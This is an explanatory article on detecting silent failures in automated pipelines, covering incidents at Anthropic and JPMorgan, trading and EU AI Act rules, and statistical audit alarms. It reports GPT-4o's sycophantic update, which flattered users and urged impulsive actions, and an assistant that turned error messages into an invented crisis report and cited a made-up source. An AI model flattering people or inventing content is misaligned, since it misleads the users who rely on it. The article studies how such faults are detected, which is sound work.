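Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first its evaluations and its staff's own use did not reproduce the problems. The improvements it had promised in 2025 mostly concerned the servers, while these faults were in the program that runs on top of them. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. According to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with its users.

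Anthropic also gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the earlier finding that a more accurate checker can be more useful than one that is only different. But this is one case, the engineers already knew there was a bug, and Anthropic did not publish how many false alarms the better model raises on sound code.

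### ChatGPT's over-agreeable update

A fault that changes the tone of every reply can be detected much faster. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began to restore the previous version on Monday 28 April.

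OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days, compared with about a month for Anthropic's routing fault. OpenAI's update changed the model's manner in ordinary conversation, so users could notice the change without knowing the right answer.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. People often like to hear that they are right, so a test based on what users like may reward the fault it should expose. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let these tests overrule the testers. He may be right, but OpenAI has not published how often testers have such doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about nearly every release, always following their advice would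 block nearly all of them.

| Fault | Onset | Halt | Days | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Anthropic: corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Some replies from three models |
| Anthropic: missing likeliest token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 | Some replies from two models, perhaps three |
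| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Coding tasks on three models |
| ChatGPT: over-agreeable model | 25 April 2025 | From 28 April | 3 | Users of the updated model |

The corruption fault was the shortest of Anthropic's three server faults and the one that produced obviously strange replies. Seven faults are too few to establish a pattern, and both companies chose which incidents to describe.

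### Two small collections of silent failures

Bajaj covers more organisations. The 53% of public incidents classified as silent includes five evaluation failures, which the classification treats as silent by definition. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent. Their median time to detection was two hours, compared with five days for the four cases in which a model's behaviour drifted and 30 days for the evaluation failures.

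Each median comes from four or five cases, and Bajaj assigned the labels. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents by type and agreed on every one, but this did not test the detection times. The set also includes cases that have little to do with language models, such as the accounting software behind the British Post Office's wrongful prosecutions and an error by a Waymo self-driving car.

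Wu describes a single system in much more detail, the personal assistant whose 22 incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour incident began when the assistant finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. Once the file contained text, the software told the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours the user got an empty reply to every message.

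The 60-day incident was the failed backup in which the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools. Wu found that the longest failures occurred where simple parts met, such as a program and the operating system's permissions, rather than inside complicated code. Anthropic's routing fault and the invented agency's payroll import fit this pattern.

Wu also found that the assistant's automatic checks would not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance. The checks that Wu added after each incident would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again.

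Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, since that is how about 70% of the failures were found. A company with millions of users could read only a sample of its output this way. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, because Wu built the system, used it and judged its failures with the help of an AI model but no independent reviewer.

### Errors that turn into believable stories

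Four of the incidents are of a type Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which the system turns an internal error into a fluent but false answer. A language model can therefore hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious.

In the clearest example, the assistant collected notes on technology news every night, asked a model to summarise them in batches, and then asked it to find themes in the summaries. One malformed character cut a request short, so the server rejected it with an error message. The program saved that message with the summaries instead of writing it to a log. When the model looked for themes, it found several error messages about bad requests and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to the user in the normal digest, and no check failed.

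A conventional program would probably have stopped, as the invented agency's software would if it found words in the pay field. A language model can work with almost any text, so if the agency used one to read the payroll file, the model might interpret "no data returned" as "no income" and grant the full $400.

In another incident, the assistant's evening digest received an accurate list of the day's research papers, with no label to distinguish it from the user's own work. The model concluded that the user's project had been released that day and announced it, citing an invented source. In a further incident, a weekly review failed, and a simple backup program filled the message with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The message looked normal enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

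Wu's main remedy is to keep error messages out of the text that a model reads. In the Hugging Face case, sending the log messages to a separate channel required changing one line of code. Labelling the source of each piece of text also helps, as do instructions that forbid specific kinds of invention. After Wu added such instructions to one job, those kinds of invention fell by 53% to 92%. Instructions are a weaker safeguard than removing the error messages, because they depend on the model following them.

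### One model for thousands of customers

Many organisations rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model can cause errors in every pipeline that uses it at once. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims and a school that uses it to mark essays could both start getting worse results on the same morning. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that one default could not suit them all.

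Each customer has little chance of noticing a small fault. Suppose a company sends 2,000 requests a day and normally gets 100 bad replies, give or take 10. A fault that spoils another 0.8% of replies adds 16, which could easily be chance on any one day. If the provider has 1,000 such customers, the fault adds 16,000 bad replies to the usual 100,000, which would be obvious if somebody could count them. The provider usually can't, because it doesn't know which replies were bad, and a customer who may know sees only its own.

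A customer may also draw the wrong conclusion from its own tests. If its software hasn't changed, it may blame the wording of its requests or the variety of its cases. It can usually choose a dated version of a model to avoid unexpected updates, but this would not have helped against Anthropic's server faults, which changed the replies without changing the model.

Customers can learn more by sharing what they observe. According to Bajaj, developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

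A company that sent the same requests to the same model through two suppliers and compared the replies could have detected some of the faults as a drop in quality from one supplier. Claude was also available through Amazon and Google, where the corruption fault did not occur and the routing fault was much rarer, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. A second model from the same provider would be a poorer comparison if it ran on the same servers, and the same applies to models that judge other models.

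After the halt, the errors are harder to repair than they were at Equifax, which could recalculate every score with the corrected code. Running a customer's old request again gives a different reply each time, and the provider may not be allowed to read either the old reply or the new one. In April 2026 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, whether or not the faults had affected them. Any mistakes the model had already written into their programs stayed there until somebody found them.

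## Automatic checks and limits that can stop a pipeline

Anthropic discovered its faults mainly through users' complaints, which took weeks to add up. Software can react within seconds if it has something to compare, and several useful comparisons can be made without knowing the right decision in any live case. For example, an agency can find that it sent more payments than it approved without knowing what anyone should have received.

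| Check | What it compares | Reaction time | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation check | Two totals that must agree | Seconds to a day | Lost or duplicated cases | Wrong decisions included in both totals |
| Hard limit | A running total or rate with a fixed maximum | Seconds | Runaway volume or cost | Errors at normal volume |
| Known-answer test | The decision on a planted case with the correct one | Depends on how often staff plant a case | Any fault that affects the planted case | Faults in cases unlike it |
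| Staged release | Decisions by the new version and the old one | Hours to days | Large changes caused by the new version | Small changes and faults in both versions |
| Input or output monitor | Today's cases or decisions with earlier ones | Hours to a day | Sudden shifts | Slow drift and faults present from the start |

### Reconciliation checks

Every claim that the hypothetical benefit agency receives should be counted as decided, pending or withdrawn. If 50,000 claims arrive and the three counts total 49,200, the pipeline has lost 800 claims. Some differences are harmless, such as a bank transfer that clears a day late, so the agency has to tolerate a small gap, and the check will miss any fault smaller than that.

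Knight Capital had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, now describes almost exactly this control in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It expects firms to compare the combined size of the child orders with the size of the parent order they came from, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot keep trading. Limiting the size of each child order is not enough because each one can be small.

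The payroll fault would pass a check of approved payments against bank transfers, because both would include the same $125. To catch it, the agency needs a total from outside its own pipeline. If the payroll company's ledger showed that the 1,000 affected claimants reassessed today earned $300,000 in the fortnight, while the agency's import added up to $650,000, the difference would be obvious on day 0. But if the payroll company calculated its total from the faulty export instead of its ledger, both figures would be $650,000.

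The comparison can also be wrong. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. One of the tools that should have revealed this tested whether one count was less than another instead of whether the two were equal, and reported success for a failed installation. Wu later added a program that compares the list of jobs that should exist with those scheduled.

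### Hard limits

A hard limit sets a maximum for something the pipeline can count, such as payments per day or money spent. It can stop the pipeline as soon as the total exceeds the maximum, but only if the fault raises the total. The invented agency pays about $15 million a day, so it might set its limit at $18 million. The payroll error reduces payments by $175,000 a day, about 1%, so it would never trigger that limit.

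A limit on how much a payment can change at once would work better. The shop assistant's payment fell 58%, from $300 to $125, so a rule that holds any payment that falls by more than half would have caught the fault on the first day. The rule would miss the same fault for a colleague who earns $150 a fortnight, or $325 a month, because her payment would fall only 23%, from $375 to $287.50. It would also hold payments to people who had really found better jobs, and staff would have to check those cases.

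Organisations can also limit how quickly they increase a pipeline's volume. If HMRC had required a few hundred Child Benefit cases to be decided before each increase in its weekly checks, the volume would have stayed low until at least October.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test sends a planted case through the pipeline and compares the decision with the correct one, which staff worked out in advance. If the agency plants a case of a given type every hour, it can detect a fault in how the pipeline handles that type within about an hour.

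The planted case has to enter where real cases do. If the agency's staff typed an invented claimant with $300 of pay into the payment software, the answer would be $300 every day, and the test would miss the payroll error. They would need an invented employee in the payroll company's system, so that her pay passed through the faulty export, and another for each of the other payroll suppliers. They would also need a way to cancel the payments without changing how the software treated these employees.

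The number of planted cases matters because a fault may leave most cases unchanged. The fault in Equifax's server left about 88% of its mortgage scores unaffected. A single planted credit file, if it resembled a typical customer's, would have had about a 12% chance of revealing the error. With 20 varied files, the chance would have been 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Staff could improve the chance further by choosing files sensitive to likely faults, such as one with an account that turns ten years old today.

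### Staged release with a comparison group

In a staged release, an organisation sends a small share of cases to a new version of its software and compares the results with the old version's. Suppose the invented agency also decides 50,000 new applications a day and normally denies 10%. For one day, it sends a random 1%, or 500 applications, to the new version.

If the new version is no different from the old one, it should deny about 50 of the 500 applications, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7. The other 49,500 applications give the old version's rate to within about 0.13 percentage points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small group. Suppose the agency raises an alarm at 64 denials, about two standard deviations above 50.

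| True denial rate of the new version | Expected denials out of 500 | Chance of an alarm | Extra denials per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 50 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 11% | 55 | 11% | 500 |
| 12% | 60 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 15% | 75 | 93% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 100 | Nearly 100% | 5,000 |

The trial would almost certainly catch a jump to 15% or 20%. A rise to 12% would pass about two times in three, and the agency would then deny 1,000 more people every day. The trial also limits harm, since a version that denies 15% would produce 25 extra denials that day instead of 2,500. Sending 5% of applications to the new version would cut the random variation in the denial rate by more than half, but would expose five times as many people to any fault.

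A fault that affects everyone in a small segment can change the overall denial rate only slightly. If the new version denies everyone from one employer group that makes up 2% of applicants, the trial will include about ten of them. Nine of the ten would normally have qualified, so the expected number of denials rises by nine, to 59, and the alarm goes off only about a quarter of the time. Checking that segment separately would show ten denials out of ten. After full release, the fault would wrongly deny 900 people a day.

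The agency could avoid most of this uncertainty by running both versions on the same applications and acting only on the old version's decisions. The nine changed decisions would then appear as nine disagreements, because there would be no random differences between two groups of applicants. The new version's decisions would not affect anyone, so the agency could test it on all 50,000 applications. The agency would still have to judge which disagreements were errors and which were improvements.

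Neither method can reveal a fault that affects both versions equally, such as the one in the payroll export. A trial also tests only the conditions that occur while it lasts, which is probably why Knight's staged installation revealed nothing.

### Monitors of inputs and decisions

An input monitor compares today's cases with earlier ones, for example by average pay or the share of blank fields. An output monitor does the same for decisions, for example by the share of applications denied. Both are easy to run because the pipeline already records the data.

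How the monitor groups the cases can matter more than how often it runs. If the average claimant earns $300 a fortnight and the 2% of pay figures that come from one payroll supplier jump to $650, the average for all claimants rises to $307, which could easily be a normal week, but the average for that supplier more than doubles.

The monitor also needs a sensible reference period. Comparing with the same month last year would catch more slow drift than comparing with the previous day, but it would also react to genuine changes such as a rise in the minimum wage. Neither comparison would help much if a rule has been wrong since the pipeline started, as with Robodebt's income averaging, because the earlier decisions contain the same error.

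Organisations often add monitors only after something has gone wrong. *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (Srinivas, Husain and colleagues, 2024) examined 30,920 monitors on 791 Microsoft services, about 39 per service. It describes a trial-and-error process in which engineers may miss an important monitor until an incident occurs, while redundant monitors produce needless alerts. The researchers built a tool to recommend what to monitor, but left out alarm thresholds, which they called "more of an art than an exact science". They did not measure how many incidents the missing monitors had caused.

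### Alerts and automatic stops

When a check finds a problem, it can alert staff while the pipeline keeps running, or it can stop the pipeline automatically. After an alert, the exposure grows until someone reads the alert, accepts it and acts. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but it also holds up correct decisions, even when the alarm is false.

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm the fault would do while staff investigate, and C the cost of stopping for that long. An automatic stop is worthwhile if:

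p × H > C

Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so if staff had needed ten minutes to investigate, H would have been $100 million. If stopping the router for those ten minutes cost $500,000 in delayed orders, the stop would be worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than a 0.5% chance of being real. A firm facing faults this expensive should therefore accept many false stops.

At the invented agency, the payroll error does $175,000 of harm if staff need a day to investigate. Stopping all payments would delay money for 50,000 people, and if a day's delay costs each of them $10, C is $500,000. The stop would do more harm than the error even if the alarm were certainly real. But if the agency holds only the 1,000 payments that depend on the suspect supplier, C falls to $10,000, and the stop is worthwhile if p is above about 6%. The agency could reduce C further by paying those claimants the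 same amount as last fortnight until staff have checked.

These figures assume that staff investigate within a day. In the invented case, the claimants' calls sat in a log for months, and the harm over 290 days was about $50 million. An organisation that responds to alerts less reliably has stronger reasons to let the software stop automatically.

Letting the software repair faults as well is riskier. Wu's program compared declared jobs with scheduled ones and could also correct the schedule, but a bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times. Wu then stopped the audits from making changes.

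### The trading rules

Trading regulators have written more of these controls into law than most other regulators have. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker must also send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately, review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that the controls comply.

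The SEC's market access rule lets each broker set its own limits and does not specify how quickly a broker must notice a fault. The rule applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but the firm's controls still did not cover its router.

The EU's technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific.

| Article | What an investment firm must do |
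|---|---|
| 8 | Set limits on the instruments, orders, positions and trading venues of an algorithm before it goes live |
| 10 | Test each year that its systems and controls can handle twice the highest volumes of the past six months |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality") |
| 15 | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, limit the number of messages, and switch off a strategy that repeats too often until a designated employee turns it back on |
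| 16 | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| 17 | Reconcile its trading records with those of exchanges, brokers and others, in real time if they supply the data in real time |

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible". At its average pace, Knight would have built up about $12.5 million of unwanted positions in five seconds and another $150 million during each minute that staff spent deciding. The kill function would have cancelled waiting orders but could not have reversed completed trades. The automatic switch-off in Article 15 would therefore have been the most useful of these controls for a fault like Knight's, provided it covered the router.

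ESMA's non-binding briefing describes two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader may not override it or split the order to get around it. A soft block has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who can proceed after an active step such as re-entering the order. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. A firm can therefore set a low warning threshold without stopping every order that exceeds it.

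ESMA based this guidance partly on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Staged release has the same weakness if each version is compared only with the one before. In the invented agency, five successive updates that each raised the denial rate by one percentage point would probably all pass the trial, taking the rate from 10% to 15%.

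### JPMorgan's missing orders

A monitor that receives no data raises no alerts, just like one that finds nothing wrong. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, had a gap in the data reaching its trading surveillance for about seven years.

Banks must monitor their own and their clients' trading for signs of manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders he intends to cancel. JPMorgan used software that scanned orders and trades and flagged suspicious patterns. In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, the bank discovered that some data had never reached the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found in its 2024 order *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* that there were such gaps on at least 30 trading venues worldwide, some dating back to at least 2014.

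On one US exchange, JPMorgan failed to monitor more than 99% of order messages from 2014 to 2021, or billions of messages. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. The bank missed the messages because it had not configured some data feeds to deliver complete data to its surveillance tools.

Every quarter, the bank ran a reconciliation check to test whether some of its order and trade data had arrived complete. The check left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because the bank regarded an exchange as a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchange's data may well have been perfect, but the bank still needed to check that it had received them. Comparing the number of messages the exchange sent with the number the surveillance software read would have shown a gap of more than 99%. A quarterly comparison would probably have found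 the problem within about three months.

When JPMorgan settled charges in September 2020 that it had engaged in spoofing between 2008 and 2016, it told regulators that its improvements included surveillance of more than 40 exchanges. The bank has said it did not know about the gaps until 2021, when it disclosed them. It admitted the CFTC's findings on their scope and causes, and has said it had fixed them all by 2023.

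The CFTC's order does not establish how much misconduct, if any, the software missed. It required the bank to review the affected trading and report what it found. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, imposed a $250 million penalty, and the Federal Reserve (2024) imposed about $98.2 million. The CFTC's penalty was $200 million, but it credited $100 million paid to the other two regulators, so the total was about $448 million. In March 2026, the OCC's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2026) ended the separate order that had required corrective work.

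### Breaking the system to test the alarm

When it announced the penalty, the CFTC (2024) called on firms to use testing and other means to ensure that complete data reach their surveillance systems. In one such test, which Wu calls sabotage validation, an engineer introduces the exact fault that a check should detect, confirms that the check reports it, and then reverses the change.

Wu broke the system to test a new check, but the check still passed. The software was looking for the check's code in the wrong field of a file, and 67 existing checks had run empty code for months for the same reason. Breaking the system on purpose also exposed checks that searched the files for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

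Other alarms in Wu's system failed because they depended on conditions that a real fault could change. In one nine-hour outage, a filter for quiet hours suppressed the warnings, a second program logged the problem without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the service was working. Another time, an invalid character stopped the monitoring program, and nobody noticed for seven days. Wu now has the monitor update a file regularly, and a separate program raises an alarm if the file is too old. Alerts about the messaging service also travel by a different route from the messages.

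Wu then tested the defences with 16 deliberate faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weaknesses. The defences caught all 16 only after Wu added to them. The alarms now work for those 16 faults, but Wu's earlier audit suggests that new kinds of fault would mostly get past them.

A bank or benefit agency can often test an alarm by planting a harmless version of the fault, since it cannot freely break a live system. JPMorgan could have sent an invented spoofing pattern through each exchange's test feed, if the exchange offered one, and checked for an alert. The hypothetical agency could double the pay of its planted employees and see whether the monitor for that supplier reacts. The EU's yearly stress test is narrower, because Article 10 requires firms to show that their controls can withstand heavy volumes, not that each alarm responds to the fault it should detect.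 That test would still have been useful for Knight's position monitor, which fell behind when volume was high.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas beyond trading, though in less detail. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Their providers, usually the companies that developed them, must carry out post-market monitoring, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide, describes as monitoring a system's performance and risks after it goes on the market. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities, meaning malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to harms such as serious injury or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

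The EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law from July 2026, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

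The start date for the monitoring and reporting duties is less clear. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. It does not postpone the chapter that contains the monitoring and reporting duties (Articles 72 and 73), so these formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are not yet in force. In practice the duties will therefore probably start in December 2027 and August 2028, the dates Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives for providers' high-risk obligations in general.

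Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. The Act would probably not cover a fixed formula such as Robodebt's income averaging, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the Act's high-risk list.

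*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. Reports could help when many organisations use the same system, because the others could learn from an incident at one agency. They help the first agency much less, since a provider can report only an incident that someone has noticed. The Act has no equivalent of the trading standard's five-second limit. If a high-risk AI system made the invented agency's payroll error, its provider might have nothing to report until day 290.

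## Audit samples and statistical alarms: how long a change in the error rate takes to show

The automatic checks can run on every case because, unlike an audit, they don't require knowing the correct decision. In an audit, staff sample decisions from the live stream, judge each one again by an independent standard and count the errors. This takes time, so they can cover only a small share of the cases, and the error count varies by chance.

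Suppose a pipeline makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Staff audit 200 randomly chosen decisions a day and find four errors on average. A fault then raises the error rate to 12% in one segment that holds 5% of cases, so the overall rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. The fault causes 500 additional wrong decisions a day but raises the average audit count only from four to five. An increase of one error on a single day is hard to distinguish from chance, since auditors would find seven or more errors on about one day in nine even without a fault.

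### A running sum of evidence

One way to deal with chance is to add up the evidence from many days. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed doing this with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for quality control in factories. Before that, factories used control charts that compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored the earlier ones. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), ignoring earlier measurements can cause unacceptable delays in detecting small changes.

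To set up a CUSUM for the faulty segment, staff first choose two error rates, the normal one (2%) and one that would indicate a fault (12%). The sum starts at zero. Each audited wrong decision adds ln 6 ≈ 1.79, because a wrong decision is six times as likely at 12% as at 2%. Each audited right decision subtracts ln(0.98/0.88) ≈ 0.11, because a right decision is slightly less likely at 12%. If a subtraction would take the sum below zero, staff set it to zero. Without this floor, a year of good results would push the sum far below zero, and it would take many more wrong decisions to reveal a new fault.

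One wrong decision lifts the sum from 0 to 1.79, and 17 right ones in a row bring it back to 0. In normal operation, auditors find an error in about one of every 50 cases, so the sum usually stays close to 0. After the fault, they find one in about every eight cases, so the sum has too little time to fall back and climbs until it reaches the threshold that triggers the alarm.

### The delay formula

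After the fault, the sum rises by an average of 0.12 × 1.79 − 0.88 × 0.11 ≈ 0.12 per audited case. This is the information per case, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old error rates. If p is the old rate and q the new one:

information per case = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The expected delay then depends on how rare false alarms have to be:

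expected delay in audited cases ≈ ln(audited cases between false alarms) ÷ information per case

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to the moment a language model starts making things up, explains the logarithm in the formula's numerator as the fixed amount of evidence needed before raising an alarm, if false alarms are to stay rare. Each case supplies a little of that evidence. Because the requirement is logarithmic, going from one false alarm in 10,000 cases to one in 100,000 raises it only from 9.2 to 11.5.

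Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave Page's method its theoretical basis. He judged an alarm by its average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, after the least helpful run of earlier results. He showed that, by this standard, no alarm can do noticeably better than Page's once false alarms are very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that later work proved Page's method exactly optimal.

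These proofs assume that the cases are independent and that staff know both error rates in advance. The old rate is usually easy to estimate from past audits, but the new one is a guess. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If ordinary errors within a day have a correlation of 0.01, then by the effective-number formula 200 audits give only as much information as about 67 independent ones. Staff then need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

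### The same 200 audits, read in two ways

If the organisation accepts one false alarm a year and audits 200 cases a day, that is one false alarm per 73,000 audited cases, and ln(73,000) ≈ 11.2.

A single alarm for the whole pipeline has to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5%. The information per case is only 0.00059, so the expected delay is about 18,900 cases, or 95 days.

Now suppose that the pipeline has 20 segments of equal size, including the faulty one, and that staff audit ten cases a day in each. Each segment has its own alarm. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each alarm can give one every 20 years. That is again one per 73,000 audited cases, so the threshold stays at 11.2. In the faulty segment the information per case is 0.12, so the expected delay is 93 cases, or about 9 days.

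| | One alarm for all cases | One alarm per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the error rate | 2% to 2.5% | 2% to 12% |
| A wrong decision adds | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| A right decision subtracts | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Information per audited case | 0.00059 | 0.12 |
| Audited cases before the alarm | 18,900 | 93 |
| Days before the alarm | 95 | 9 |
| Added wrong decisions by then | 47,000 | 4,700 |

The auditors do the same amount of work in both designs. A random sample of 200 also contains about ten cases from the faulty segment, but the single alarm pools them with 190 unaffected cases.

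### How rough the formula is

The formula is an approximation that becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it is least accurate for short delays. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a similar formula for a related alarm with simulations. Their formula gave 10.3 observations for the shortest delay, about 50% more than the simulated 6.9, and 30.2 for the longest, 9% more than the simulated 27.6.

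In the example, the formula also overstates the longer delay, because each case carries so little information. A threshold of 11.2 guarantees *at least* 73,000 cases between false alarms, but the single alarm would actually have one about every 2,000 years. Staff who want one a year can set a much lower threshold. A closer approximation is:

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ D₀

expected delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ D₁

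Here h is the average height of the sum when the alarm goes off, which is slightly above the threshold. D₁ is the information per case, and D₀ is the average amount by which a case lowers the sum in normal operation (ignoring the floor). For the single alarm, D₀ is 0.00055, and h = 3.8 gives one false alarm in about 73,000 cases. The expected delay is then about 4,800 cases, or 24 days instead of 95. For the segment alarms, D₀ is 0.070 and h is 8.5, which gives 6 days instead of 9. The number of added wrong decisions falls to about 12,000 with the single alarm and about 3,100 with the segment alarms.

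Auditing by segment is therefore still about four times as fast, but not ten. Without the running sum, an alarm that goes off when a single day's audit finds 11 or more errors would also have about one false alarm a year, but would take about 80 days to detect the fault.

The organisation can also shorten the single alarm's delay from 24 days to about 15 by doing 400 audits a day. Accepting one false alarm a month instead of one a year cuts it to about 8 days, but staff would then investigate a dozen false alarms a year and might stop taking alarms seriously.

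### What segment alarms can miss

A segment alarm works well only if the fault's boundaries match the segment's. If the fault affects all 20 segments equally, each segment's error rate rises to only 2.5%. An alarm designed for 12% would almost never go off, because at 2.5% the sum still falls on average. The single alarm would detect this fault in 24 days, as before. Staff can run both kinds of alarm on the same audited cases if they raise the thresholds slightly.

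If the fault is split evenly between two segments, the rate in each rises to 7%, and an audited case then raises the sum by only a fifth as much. Nobody knows in advance which cases the next fault will affect, so it is probably best to divide cases by the parts of the pipeline that can fail, such as data suppliers, form types and software versions.

A fault that makes every decision in a segment wrong is the easiest to detect. Each wrong decision adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9, so three audited cases are enough to reach the alarm threshold of 11.2. But if the segment holds only 0.1% of the pipeline's cases, a random audit of 200 cases a day draws one from it about every five days, and the alarm takes about 15 days. Auditing small segments more heavily would help, but 200 audits a day are too few to do this for hundreds of segments.

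### A daily audit at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a daily audit at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that measures the share of views going to content that breaks a given rule. This includes content that the moderation software missed, which would not appear in a count of removals or appeals.

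Rule-breaking views are rare, so a purely random sample would contain too few. Pinterest makes an item more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or a risk model scores it as suspicious, and then corrects for this. If one item was ten times as likely to be drawn as another, each of its views counts a tenth as much. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the risk model being right, although a poor model makes it less precise.

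Pinterest draws one sample a day and breaks it down by country, part of the app and age of the content, much like the segment alarms above. A language model labels the items, and Pinterest compares its labels with human labels before launch and continuously afterwards. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. If the share changes by more than a set amount within a week, the system alerts a member of staff. Before anyone accepts a rise as real, staff have the same items labelled again and experts check those that moved the estimate most.

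The system has run daily for over a year. Its results correlate only weakly with user reports, so it seems to provide information that the reports don't. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the audit works.

Dobi and colleagues also calculate how the labeller's mistakes distort the result. Let θ be the true share of violations, r the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violations. The measured share is:

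measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If 0.1% of views break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the views it marks as violations are harmless. When violations are rare, wrongly marking harmless views therefore distorts the measured violation rate more than missing violations does. Missed errors can matter more for detecting a new fault.

### An auditor who makes the same mistake

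The 9-day figure assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong decision. If they recognise only half of the errors that the fault adds, the measured error rate in the segment rises from 2% to 7% instead of 12%, and the information per case falls from 0.12 to 0.039. By the simple formula, the delay then grows from 9 days to 29.

If the auditors recognise none of the new errors, the measured rate stays at 2% and the information per case is zero. The formula then divides 11.2 by zero and gives an infinite expected delay. The alarm will still go off about once a year by chance, and investigators will probably conclude that everything is fine.

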